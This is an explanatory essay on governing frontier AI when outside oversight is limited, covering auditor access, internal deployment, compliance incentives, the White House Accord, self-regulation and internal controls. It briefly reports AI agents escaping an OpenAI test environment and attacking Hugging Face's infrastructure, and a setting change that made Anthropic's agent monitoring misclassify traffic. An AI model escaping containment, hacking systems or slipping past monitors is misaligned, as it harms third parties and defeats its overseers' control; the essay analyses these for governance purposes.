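# Governing AI systems when external oversight is limited

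## What limited oversight means and why it arises

AI governance is the laws, institutions and company practices that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. In most industries that can hurt the public, outsiders do part of the governing. For example, US government researchers crash new cars into walls, publish the data and set national safety standards. But the US government has largely trusted the AI industry to police itself, as the Associated Press noted in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

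External oversight means examination of an AI system or its developer by people who do not answer to the developer and who can report or act on what they find. Regulators, government testing institutes and private auditors can all qualify. A company's own safety team does not qualify, though it may know more about the model than anyone else, because its members answer to the company. A consultant who has full access but is not allowed to share the findings with anyone does not qualify either.

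The problem is most severe with frontier developers, the companies that build models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most of what an overseer would want to know about their systems is stored on the companies' own servers or known by their staff. People disagree about who should govern these systems under those conditions: the industry, through its own rules; boards and safety teams inside each company; independent assessors whom the company lets in; or public authorities with legal powers.

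### Authority, access and capacity

An overseer lacks authority when no law lets it ask questions or require answers. It lacks access when the evidence is private or secret, with military classification as the extreme case. It lacks capacity when it has too few skilled people or too little time. These problems often occur separately, and fixing one does little to help an overseer that has another.

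The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the US Commerce Department, has little authority. It tests frontier models before release, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 assessments and had agreements with all five major US developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The agreements are voluntary. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, credits the office with some of the best technical staff in Washington but points out that nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to listen to them. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. In August the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework but kept it from the public, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.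 The UK's AI Security Institute has no regulatory powers either, though Transformer judges that it has more influence. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have published lists of vulnerabilities that the institute found in their models.

Limited access makes it hard for outsiders to judge how fast AI research is speeding up. In autumn 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated how far Anthropic's models were speeding up Anthropic's own work. It estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had held steady apart from a single jump, a reading that data on unreleased models rules out. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible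 bottlenecks, and METR stated that the redactions included some of the findings behind its conclusions about risk, so readers of the public version cannot check all of the reasoning.

The European Commission's AI Office has the legal powers that CAISI lacks. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, request access to models and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counts 36 people in the unit that exercises these powers. A Commission official told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the whole office has 145 staff, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the 2027 budget.

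The office did move quickly. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, including one batch to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Reading the replies to that batch alone is a lot of work for a team of that size. CAISI is also short of capacity. The Associated Press puts its allocation at 10 million dollars a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

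Outside evaluators also have limited time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the UK institute and the evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. They argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually run existing tests and catch obvious problems, but cannot design new tests or repeat the ones that failed.

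### Kinds of access

An outsider who is allowed to examine an AI system may still see very little of it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) uses terms from software testing that most later work also uses.

With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs to the finished model and reads the outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit should include at least this much access, because the results concern the actual system and not a description of it. There are far too many possible inputs to try them all, so a finite set of queries can show that a fault exists but cannot, without further assumptions, show that there are none. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. The auditor also cannot tell whether a refusal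 comes from the model or from a filter in front of it. Some developers ease these limits by supplying a version of the model without safety training, or by showing the reasoning the model writes out before it answers.

White-box access lets auditors examine a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its activations (the signals inside it as it handles an input) and its gradients (which indicate how small changes would alter the result). Auditors can use gradients to calculate inputs that make the model fail, whereas black-box testers have to search for them. Auditors can also train the model further, which matters because a small number of harmful examples can undo almost all of its safety training and expose abilities that the training had only hidden.

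Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a model flatters its users' politics. Black-box tests can counter this worry only with examples of conversations in which the model did not flatter the user. Showing that the model's internal signals contain no information about whether the user is conservative or liberal would be much stronger evidence. However, the tools for reading internals are still imperfect, and nobody has thoroughly analysed a whole frontier model. Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access and takes many forms, such as seeing the probability that the model gives to each possible next word.

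Even complete access to a model's internals reveals little about how the company made it, what the company uses it for or who decided that it was safe. To learn these things, an auditor needs access to training data, code, documents and internal test results, which Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets, for instance, found child-abuse material that earlier checks had missed. Documents also let an outsider test a company's argument. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* uses non-public material to examine Anthropic's February 2026 argument that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. It concludes that the company's report did not adequately support that claim, though this does not mean that the risk is high.

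Assessors can learn more when they also have access to staff and live systems. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors the AI agents at work inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tester found that changing a single setting made the monitoring system misclassify the agents' traffic, which substantially reduced the chance that Anthropic would monitor it. Querying the model would not have exposed this fault, because it lay in the systems around the model. But these assessors depend on what the company chooses to show them. When METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, went to OpenAI that summer to investigate how its models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, they could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure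 data.

Outsiders mostly get the weakest kind of access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that access remains at the developer's discretion and that evaluators rarely if ever see training data, model internals or even basic documentation. Developers have some legitimate reasons to limit access. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design to a skilled analyst, leaked weights would let anyone misuse the model, and working with outside evaluators takes up engineers' time. Casper and colleagues think that remote interfaces, secure rooms and confidentiality contracts can reduce the risk of leaks to about what a company already accepts from its own employees. They also note that developers have strong incentives to limit access where no law requires them to grant it. When Google lobbied on the EU's draft AI law in 2021, it argued that there would always be better ways to verify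 a system's performance than direct access to its source code.

### Systems that never leave the company

All of this assumes that the outsider knows the system exists. Outsiders often don't know about systems in internal deployment, which means use only within the organisation that built them. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) distinguish internal deployment from development by whether the system is already doing work that the company relies on. Such a system may write the company's code, run experiments or start the training of other models, often with fewer safeguards than a public product. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that AI generated about 90% of the code inside the company.

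When a developer releases an AI system publicly, users' complaints, researchers' tests, press coverage and rivals' scrutiny provide evidence about it, whether or not the developer wants this. Internal use produces none of this evidence, even though it affects which products come out later and how soon. Kwon and Casper found three gaps in the main American and European rules for frontier AI as of January 2026.

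First, the scope of oversight is unclear. Most duties begin when a model reaches customers. California and New York extend some duties to models that a company uses "extensively" inside, but neither state defines the word. A narrow definition would invite evasion, while a broad one could burden ordinary research. Research is also hard to separate from operational use, because a model that helps to build its successor is doing both at once.

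The rules also rely on one-off or periodic checks, while internal systems keep changing. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that passes an assessment in January. Through February, engineers retrain it daily on company data and connect it to new tools. By March it may be substantially different, yet the company has no duty to report this if it classed each change as immaterial. The European code ties new assessments to real changes in capability, which is better than a fixed schedule, but the company still judges which changes count.

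Finally, regulators cannot know which systems exist. They need facts about a system's training, abilities and uses to establish jurisdiction over it, but they cannot compel disclosure of those facts until they have jurisdiction. New York's registration duty identifies developers but not the systems each one runs internally. Both states require quarterly summaries of internal risk, which help somewhat, but neither state can independently verify them. The AI Office can now demand documents, but this power works only if officials know what to ask for. Kwon and Casper think the problem can be solved. They point to US nuclear inspectors, who work on site with real-time monitoring data under rules that protect commercial secrets.

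### When compliance pays

Shortages of oversight matter partly because of what they do to a company's incentives. Suppose that a company gains g by breaking a rule, that an overseer catches it with probability p, and that it then loses s through a fine, lost business or some other cost. The company has a financial reason to comply only if

p × s > g

Suppose a developer can gain g = 100 million dollars by skipping a required round of safety tests and releasing early. The regulator inspects one release in five and, when it inspects, notices a skipped test half the time, so p = 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The penalty is s = 50 million dollars. The expected loss is 0.1 × 50 million = 5 million dollars, so a company that cares only about money will skip the tests and expect a net gain of 95 million dollars.

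When outsiders see little, a higher p has to come mostly from inside the company, through staff who can report safely, tamper-proof records, or on-site assessors. Kwon and Casper regard whistleblower protection as essential, because insiders may be the only reliable source of information about violations. In the example, though, detection alone is not enough, because even if p rose to 1, the company would lose 50 million and keep 100 million.

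If only the penalty s were raised, it would have to exceed 1 billion dollars to outweigh the gain at the original probability p. A fine of 3% of turnover, the European ceiling, reaches that amount only for a company with annual turnover above about 33 billion. Reducing the gain g is less discussed. Much of the gain from skipping a test is a head start over competitors, so a rule that delays all companies equally shrinks it. Cheaper compliance also reduces g, and the standard contracts that Charnock and colleagues suggest for on-site assessments would help a little. These changes can also be combined. With p = 0.4, s = 200 million and g = 60 million, the expected loss of 80 million exceeds the gain, although none of these changes would have been enough alone.

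The remaining option is to change what the decision-makers value. A board that would give up more than 95 million dollars to avoid releasing an untested model will comply at the original figures, with no help from the regulator.

The formula treats the company as one calculating person. Real decisions depend on what executives believe p to be, and a manager who collects a bonus this year may have left before the penalty arrives. The formula also leaves out honest mistakes. Anthropic did not know about the flaw that METR found in its monitoring, and a larger fine could have helped only by making the company search harder. Finally, the formula does not account for harm too large to repay. A company can lose no more than it owns, so if a breach could do a trillion dollars of damage and the company is worth $50 billion, s cannot exceed $50 billion, whatever penalty the law sets. For harms of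 that size, the company has to be penalized for skipping the test, while there is still time to run it.

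## The case for industry self-regulation

Supporters of self-regulation think the AI industry should do most of the safety testing itself, including writing the tests, running them and noticing when a company skips one. Companies would write, apply and enforce the rules, individually or through an industry body. Few supporters want the government to have no role. In the more developed proposals, technical experts do the daily work while a public agency supervises and can overrule them.

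### Why let companies write the rules

Companies know the most about their own systems. In WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026), Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who used to lead responsible AI policy at Google, says company staff see problems first because they often work with models more advanced than those available to the public. A regulator can hire experts, but the EU's small enforcement unit must cover the whole industry. Company staff do miss problems, such as the flaw METR's tester found in Anthropic's monitoring, but the tester needed access inside the company to find it, which supports the view that the useful knowledge is there.

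Companies can also change their rules faster than regulators can. The National Law Review warns that a regulation prescribing every technical safeguard could soon be obsolete, and American agencies cannot easily revise one. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to the important ones, and companies can then challenge the final rule in court. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, so an agency that stretches an old statute to cover AI takes a bigger legal risk. A company can rewrite its testing policy in an afternoon, but it can weaken the policy just as quickly, so supporters of self-regulation need a reason to expect that it won't.

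One argument for self-regulation is that an accident at one AI company hurts all of them. In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's infrastructure, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. OpenAI paused some of its training, but the consequences spread beyond OpenAI. In September Amodei cited the incident in an essay urging the whole industry to slow down until safety research caught up. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX joined him the same day, and by the end of the month President Trump was discussing AI risk with industry leaders at the White House. Most customers cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, so they may come to distrust both. US nuclear operators reasoned similarly when they set up their own inspection body after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

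Mehta thinks the companies' biggest incentive to regulate themselves is the need for trust. Polls show that people in America and Europe are very sceptical of AI, and the companies want those people as users. Mehta adds that many employees are worried about the risks.

Self-regulation could also serve as a trial run for legislation. Wildeford argues in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that lawmakers have little precedent for judging which AI rules will work and which will backfire, and that companies can provide some by trying practices voluntarily first. Wildeford considers this a common path for industrial safety standards, citing early aviation. Someone who eventually wants binding law could accept this argument. But lawmakers learn from a trial only if they find out how it went, and companies have a reason to publish their successes and withhold other results.

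### From a voluntary code to an industry regulator

The weakest form of self-regulation is a code that companies sign and then interpret for themselves, such as the commitments that the Biden White House obtained from AI companies in 2023. An industry association can add shared research and common standards. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded one, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023 to support safety research, identify good practice and share information, rather than to inspect or punish its members. An association could go further by making an outside audit a condition of membership.

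The strongest form of self-regulation is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that sets rules for its members, checks that they comply and can punish breaches. The usual American model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that AI companies and lawmakers have come to support the idea of a "FINRA for AI", and outlines how one might work. Accredited evaluators would test frontier models before release, monitor them afterwards and audit the developers' risk management. The organisation could investigate weak safeguards, require fixes or recommend that a model lose its certification. A federal agency would review the most important standards and make the final decision whenever a model might be blocked.

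An industry self-regulatory body could ease the problem of access by having members agree to open their records and systems to inspectors as a condition of joining. The inspectors could be specialists whom a government salary would not attract. But the threat of expulsion works only if membership is worth keeping. Expulsion from FINRA can end a broker's business because most brokers cannot practically operate without belonging to it. An AI developer that left a purely voluntary body could keep selling its models.

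### Free riding

Companies may all want a safer industry while each prefers that the others pay for it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that six companies can each adopt a safety measure at a cost of 10. Each adoption makes an industry-wide scandal less likely, which is worth 3 to each of the six, including the one that pays.

Each adoption brings the group 6 × 3 = 18 at a cost of 10, so the group as a whole benefits. But the company that adopts the measure gets back only 3, which leaves it 7 worse off. If all six adopt it, each ends up with 18 − 10 = 8. If one company refuses while the other five adopt it, that company gets 5 × 3 = 15 at no cost, which is again 7 more than it would get by adopting. A company is 7 better off refusing whatever the others do, so it gains by adopting only if the expected penalty for refusing exceeds 7. In the earlier formula, g is 7, and an industry body that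 detects half of all refusals has to impose a penalty above 14.

A smaller group might hold together without penalties. If n companies adopt the measure, each of them gets 3n − 10, which is positive once n reaches 4. Suppose four companies agree to adopt it, and each knows the deal will collapse if anyone leaves. Each gets 2 by staying and nothing by leaving, so they stay. The other two companies have no reason to join, because each already gets 12 as an outsider and would get only 15 − 10 = 5 as the fifth member.

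Governments can also reward companies that take part. One Indian proposal would back voluntary commitments with government procurement and other incentives. In the example, a public contract worth more than 7, open only to companies that adopt the measure, would have the same effect as a penalty of that size. Officials would still have to check which companies had adopted the measure, or they could reward some that had only promised to.

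Real companies differ more than these six. A developer that expects an accident to ruin it may value the measure at more than 10 and adopt it without pressure. A measure that delays a release can cost more because the developer may lose customers to a competitor. Voluntary rules are therefore most likely to produce safety measures that are cheap or that protect the company itself, and penalties matter most for other measures.

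### The White House Accord

The largest current experiment in AI self-regulation began on 29 September 2026, when Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration now officially uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, according to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

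The Accord fits on one page. The Tribune and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) both reproduce most of its text. The signers wrote that each company "should implement" four layers of controls and audits:

1. "Robust internal controls" that track, both in training and in use, what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. The areas to watch include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
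2. An internal team with the power to ensure that the controls work and that "any issues are remediated".
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".
4. An "independent committee of the board of directors" to oversee the work, receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensure that problems get fixed.

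In the third layer, the auditor checks only whether the company's controls operate as the company intended, so a weak control that works as designed could pass. None of the four layers requires an auditor to judge whether a model is safe enough to release.

The signers word some commitments more strongly than others. They "believe" that each company "should" implement the layers, but they say they "will meet regularly" to set standards and best practices. They later add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it. They also acknowledge that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

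The National Law Review points out that the signers set no qualifications or independence standards for auditors, no testing methods and no duty to publish results. They also named no agency to supervise compliance, set no penalty for failing to comply, and did not specify what a board committee must do when an auditor reports a serious problem. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government has not appointed a common auditor, so each company can pick its own.

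The original text had no dates either. Officials and the six companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The promise of a board committee is weaker. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that companies "will aim to" have one meet by the end of January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and all the pledges remain voluntary.

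### Would the Accord pass as a government agreement?

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments for national security risks and can negotiate conditions with the companies involved. By law, those conditions must be effective, verifiable, monitorable, and enforceable. Connor Martin, a former CFIUS deputy director, uses these criteria to assess the Accord in *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations.

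An agreement is effective if following it would reduce the risk. Martin finds promising ideas in the Accord, and the clause on hacking at least addresses the kind of failure that occurred at OpenAI in July. But much depends on the word "robust", which the signers did not define. *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) objects that companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

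Martin's larger worry is that the Accord does not change the companies' commercial incentives. In 2025 Anthropic had an operating loss of $8 billion on revenue of $4.6 billion. A company in that position has a business reason to move money into safety only if an extra dollar spent on safety earns as much as one spent on capability. This is the free-rider problem again, and large losses add to the pressure.

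An agreement is verifiable only if someone can tell whether a company has complied. Martin says that any government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from a CFIUS agreement, because nobody can prove that a company has broken a sentence that relies on them. The December deadlines help because a company either has or hasn't hired an auditor by a certain date, although outsiders still depend on the company to announce it. It is much harder to establish whether the auditor is any good.

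Monitoring is weaker still. The administration's task force can ask about progress at its meetings, but the auditors' reports go to a committee of the company's board. The National Law Review points out that the public may have to take the company's word for whether it passed. As for enforcement, Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but signers face no stated penalty for ignoring it.

The Accord is weak, though it is perhaps unfair to hold a one-page pledge to the standard of a CFIUS agreement. CFIUS has legal authority over the deals it reviews, so companies have a strong reason to accept its terms. The White House had no comparable power to demand the promises it was asking for.

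### What supporters reply

Supporters argue that the Accord can be enforced. Mehta and the Cato Institute, in its review of the Accord, both point out that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that break public promises. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the task force that oversees the Accord. The FTC would probably base a case on the sentence in which the companies declare themselves "committed", while a defence lawyer would point to the words "believe" and "should".

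The Cato Institute also sees advantages in the Accord's looseness. Companies can choose a technically able auditor without waiting for the government to license one, and an audit can reveal a faulty process before anybody gets hurt. If harm does occur, the records could help a court distinguish recklessness from an honest accident or a gap in the best practice of the time. This gives companies some reason to take their audits seriously even if no regulator reads them. I think this is a better reply than the appeal to the FTC because it doesn't require an agency to bring a case, though the court would need access to the records and the harm would have to be one it can remedy.

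New companies are a problem even for supporters of self-regulation, because a future frontier developer that never signed the Accord would have made no commitments under it. Courts might eventually hold non-signers to the four layers as standard industry practice, but the Cato Institute concedes that this would take time and litigation. Meanwhile, a non-signer could benefit from any public trust the Accord creates without paying for an auditor, much like the two companies outside the group of four in the example.

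The Cato Institute also worries that the vagueness leaves companies open to arbitrary enforcement. Nobody has settled who decides whether controls are "robust", or whether a clean audit protects a company from prosecution. Officials could use that latitude to punish a company they dislike. Clearer duties would therefore help both companies and the public. The National Law Review thinks the Accord may matter most as a template for a law that defines those duties.

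### Antitrust

Self-regulation requires agreements between competitors, which antitrust law restricts. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that coordinated commitments to slow AI development raise significant issues under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, because opponents can describe them as agreements to restrict output or slow innovation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which covers some joint research and standard-setting, offers only partial protection.

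Even the companies' promise to meet regularly on standards may create antitrust problems, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Private plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

The legal risk probably varies with the rule. A shared method for testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon leaves companies free to compete on almost everything else. An agreement that nobody releases a model until everyone has finished testing is much closer to a cartel. Unfortunately, that kind of rule also does the most to remove the head start a company gains by skipping tests.

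Amodei has asked the government to waive antitrust restrictions so that companies can work together on safety. Martin thinks companies could plausibly read Trump's signature on the Accord as a signal that federal enforcers would not bring antitrust cases against them, though it is unclear whether Trump meant to endorse the request. Such a signal would not stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing, and a later administration could reverse it. Lasting protection would have to come from Congress. This weakens the claim that self-regulation is a faster alternative to legislation, at least for rules about pace.

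Congress would also have reason to attach conditions to an exemption. The Cato Institute observes that smaller developers had no say when the six companies agreed on the Accord. Large companies that write an industry's rules can make compliance expensive enough to keep rivals out, even unintentionally.

### The limits of copying FINRA

A law could make free riding much harder by creating an official self-regulatory organisation and requiring frontier developers to join. A company that refused to comply could then lose its right to release a model. But giving a private body that much power raises constitutional objections, and the Cato Institute's account of FINRA shows how they arise.

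The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left stock exchanges with wide discretion to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, compared the government's role to a shotgun kept behind the door, loaded but preferably never used. The Maloney Act extended this approach to securities traded outside the exchanges and led to the creation of FINRA's predecessor. Over the following decades, the industry bodies sometimes fell short of what the public needed. In 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to review the bodies' rules and disciplinary decisions, change their rules and enforce the law directly. Private bodies still do much of the daily work, but the government increasingly sets the rules. The Cato Institute accepts that some of this shift was justified.

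The Constitution also generally bars Congress from giving private parties coercive power over others without government supervision. Courts have allowed private bodies to help with regulation when public officials supervise them and keep the final authority. In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded at a preliminary stage that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the merits. The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a more recent private regulator empowered by Congress, has faced similar challenges.

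A self-regulatory body for AI would invite the same lawsuits. If it could revoke a certification that developers needed to release a model, a single decision might cost a company billions of dollars. The body would risk losing in court if it were loosely supervised, but tight supervision would bring the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid. Delays would be particularly damaging in AI, where a model may be out of date before its developer's appeal is over.

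The Cato Institute proposes dividing the work among several smaller private bodies, each overseen by an agency with expertise in the field. A cybersecurity body might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and a body for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. The private bodies could set standards, test models and recommend fixes. A federal agency would make any decision to compel disclosure, impose sanctions or block a release, or would promptly review it before it took effect. Congress would set deadlines for these reviews. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would decide which models are capable enough to be covered and set minimum tests that every private body must apply.

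This would reduce the constitutional risk, since the private bodies would use less coercion. It might also produce better tests, because the bodies could check one another's work. But companies might seek out the most lenient body, as the Cato Institute acknowledges, and a general-purpose model could need approval from several bodies at once. The plan also does not make clear who would handle the risk that first alarmed the industry, that a model escapes its developer's control. CAISI might do that work, but it would first need more staff and the legal authority it now lacks.

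## The case for controls inside the company

An AI model may change before an outside agency finishes reviewing a decision about it. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that engineers retrain daily. Only people inside the company can watch such a system every day. They can read its logs, cut off its access to a tool and shut it down the same afternoon. Supporters of internal controls therefore want the people who make decisions about AI models to be responsible for governing them, through internal procedures, teams and boards that can detect, delay or stop unsafe decisions.

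The case for internal controls is strongest for models that are never released to the public. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expected developers to use their most capable systems internally first, and perhaps never to release some of them. Anthropic now has such a system, which it calls Model 2. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, it scored 62.8% on a test of how far a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, another Anthropic model. Because Anthropic plans to use Model 2 only internally, any check on it has to start with the company's own staff.

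### Following one decision

Suppose a developer has finished training a model, and its researchers want to use it to write code and run experiments. The company would first consult its safety framework, the published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and how it will respond if it finds them. A framework usually sets a threshold for each capability, lists the safeguards the company will add once a model crosses it, and names the people who decide whether a model has done so.

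Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and a third covers models that could plausibly commit sabotage because people rely on them heavily and give them wide access to sensitive systems. The fourth, on automated research, is crossed if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold combined gain. Twice that pace would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81.

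Applying this threshold takes judgement. METR's estimate of Anthropic's recent progress, about twice the earlier rate, is very close to the threshold but too uncertain to show whether Anthropic has crossed it. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and how to respond to it.

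Controls inside the company depend on the team that owns the risk, usually the one that will run the model. This team tests the model, proposes who may use it and for what, and sets up the monitoring. It can decline to put the model forward, but it may also be the team that most wants to use it. In February 2026 Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing an early version of Claude Mythos Preview before letting staff use it, the first time it had run such a review ahead of internal use. A day may be enough to catch obvious misbehaviour, but it is probably too short to design new tests.

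A separate team should then try to show the owners are wrong. Anthropic (2025) tried this with a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4. Its internal Alignment Stress-Testing team and an outside organization, METR, reviewed the report, and Anthropic published both reviews. Under the current policy, Anthropic's experts draft each risk report and ask colleagues to look for gaps and weak methods. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the criticism along with the report, but the critics cannot block the model themselves.

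The managers who own a risk are a company's first line of defence, and the specialists who challenge them are the second. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, describes internal auditors as a third line that gives the board assurance, meaning justified confidence based on evidence someone has checked. Internal auditors examine whether everyone followed the company's rules and whether the rules work.

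*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into audits of the model, the systems around it and the company's governance. For a new model, auditors might check whether the tests reflected its real behaviour, whether the logs captured what staff did with it, and whether the right people signed off. Findings about the model go out of date fastest. Major releases came about every 110 days, so a company that audited its models once a year could release three between audits.

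Audits of the systems around a model cost less and need less specialised AI knowledge than audits of the model itself, and can still catch serious failures. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on its contractors' chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An auditor could have found this by checking whether the filters were on, without knowing much about how the model worked.

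Auditors usually cannot stop a project, so they report to a board that can. In 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that such checks covered AI developers' governance as a whole. Anthropic promises regular internal reviews of how it carries out its policy and a third-party review about once a year. The third party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether the resulting decisions were safe.

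The last stage is a board committee. Anthropic's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. A committee like this could ask for the test results, the challengers' objections and the auditors' findings, and block the model's deployment until someone had answered them.

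But Anthropic's policy does not normally require the board's permission. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a risk report and then send it to the board. The board has to approve the report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on a marginal-risk argument, which holds that a model adds little to the danger already posed by other companies' models. In other cases the directors could still overrule management, but staff might already be using the model. Anthropic also gives itself 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has analysed publicly.

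### A board for internal deployment

Stix and colleagues propose a stricter process, in which nobody uses a highly advanced model until a dedicated board agrees. An Internal Deployment Team of technical and governance staff would test the model, set up technical limits on its use and write a report. An Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would read the report, consult outside experts if unsure, and decide whether to allow internal use.

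If the board agreed, it would write a policy on who could use the model and for what. Security researchers with clearance might get full access, while the sales team got little or none. The policy would also cover AI systems that use other AI systems, and it would restrict access further as models became more capable. For instance, a company could cap the share of critical code that a model writes on its own.

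Stix and colleagues suggest two ways to fill the board. The company could appoint independent outside experts, either to a new body or to a group within an existing external board. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, might do the job provisionally. The paper prefers outsiders to employees because they have fewer conflicts of interest. For models that raise national security concerns, the members could instead come from government agencies, and they could require security clearances and background checks for the company's staff. A board of officials would be harder for the company to ignore, but it would also involve the government in decisions that supporters of internal controls want the company to make.

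After approval, the board could review usage daily, audit permissions after a near miss and ask the team for new test results as engineers updated the model. Software could flag unusual activity and lock out users who broke the rules. Such ongoing oversight deals with daily change much better than a single assessment does. But outside experts who meet occasionally could not review a model's use every day, so they would need their own full-time staff or have to rely on the team they oversee.

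### What makes a control independent

Extra reviewers add little if they all rely on the same evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the owners, the challengers and the auditors each miss a serious flaw 30% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss it in 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of cases. Now suppose that in one case in five the flaw lies in test data that they all use, so none of them can see it. All three then miss it in 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.027, or about 22%, of cases. A fourth reviewer with the same data would lower this only to about 21%. Reviewers who share a boss can have the same problem if the boss does not want to hear bad news.

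A reviewer's independence depends on whom the reviewer reports to, who controls the budget, who can appoint and remove the reviewer, and whether the reviewer can stop work. An auditor who reports to the board can pass on findings that the chief executive would rather keep quiet. A manager who cannot silence a safety team may still be able to weaken it by cutting its staff and computing power or replacing its head. If the team cannot stop work, the model may already be in use by the time anyone reads its objection.

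Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves deployment decisions and monitors whether the policy gets enough resources, so the role has some real power. But the officer is an employee who shares the final decision with the chief executive, and the policy does not specify who can remove the officer.

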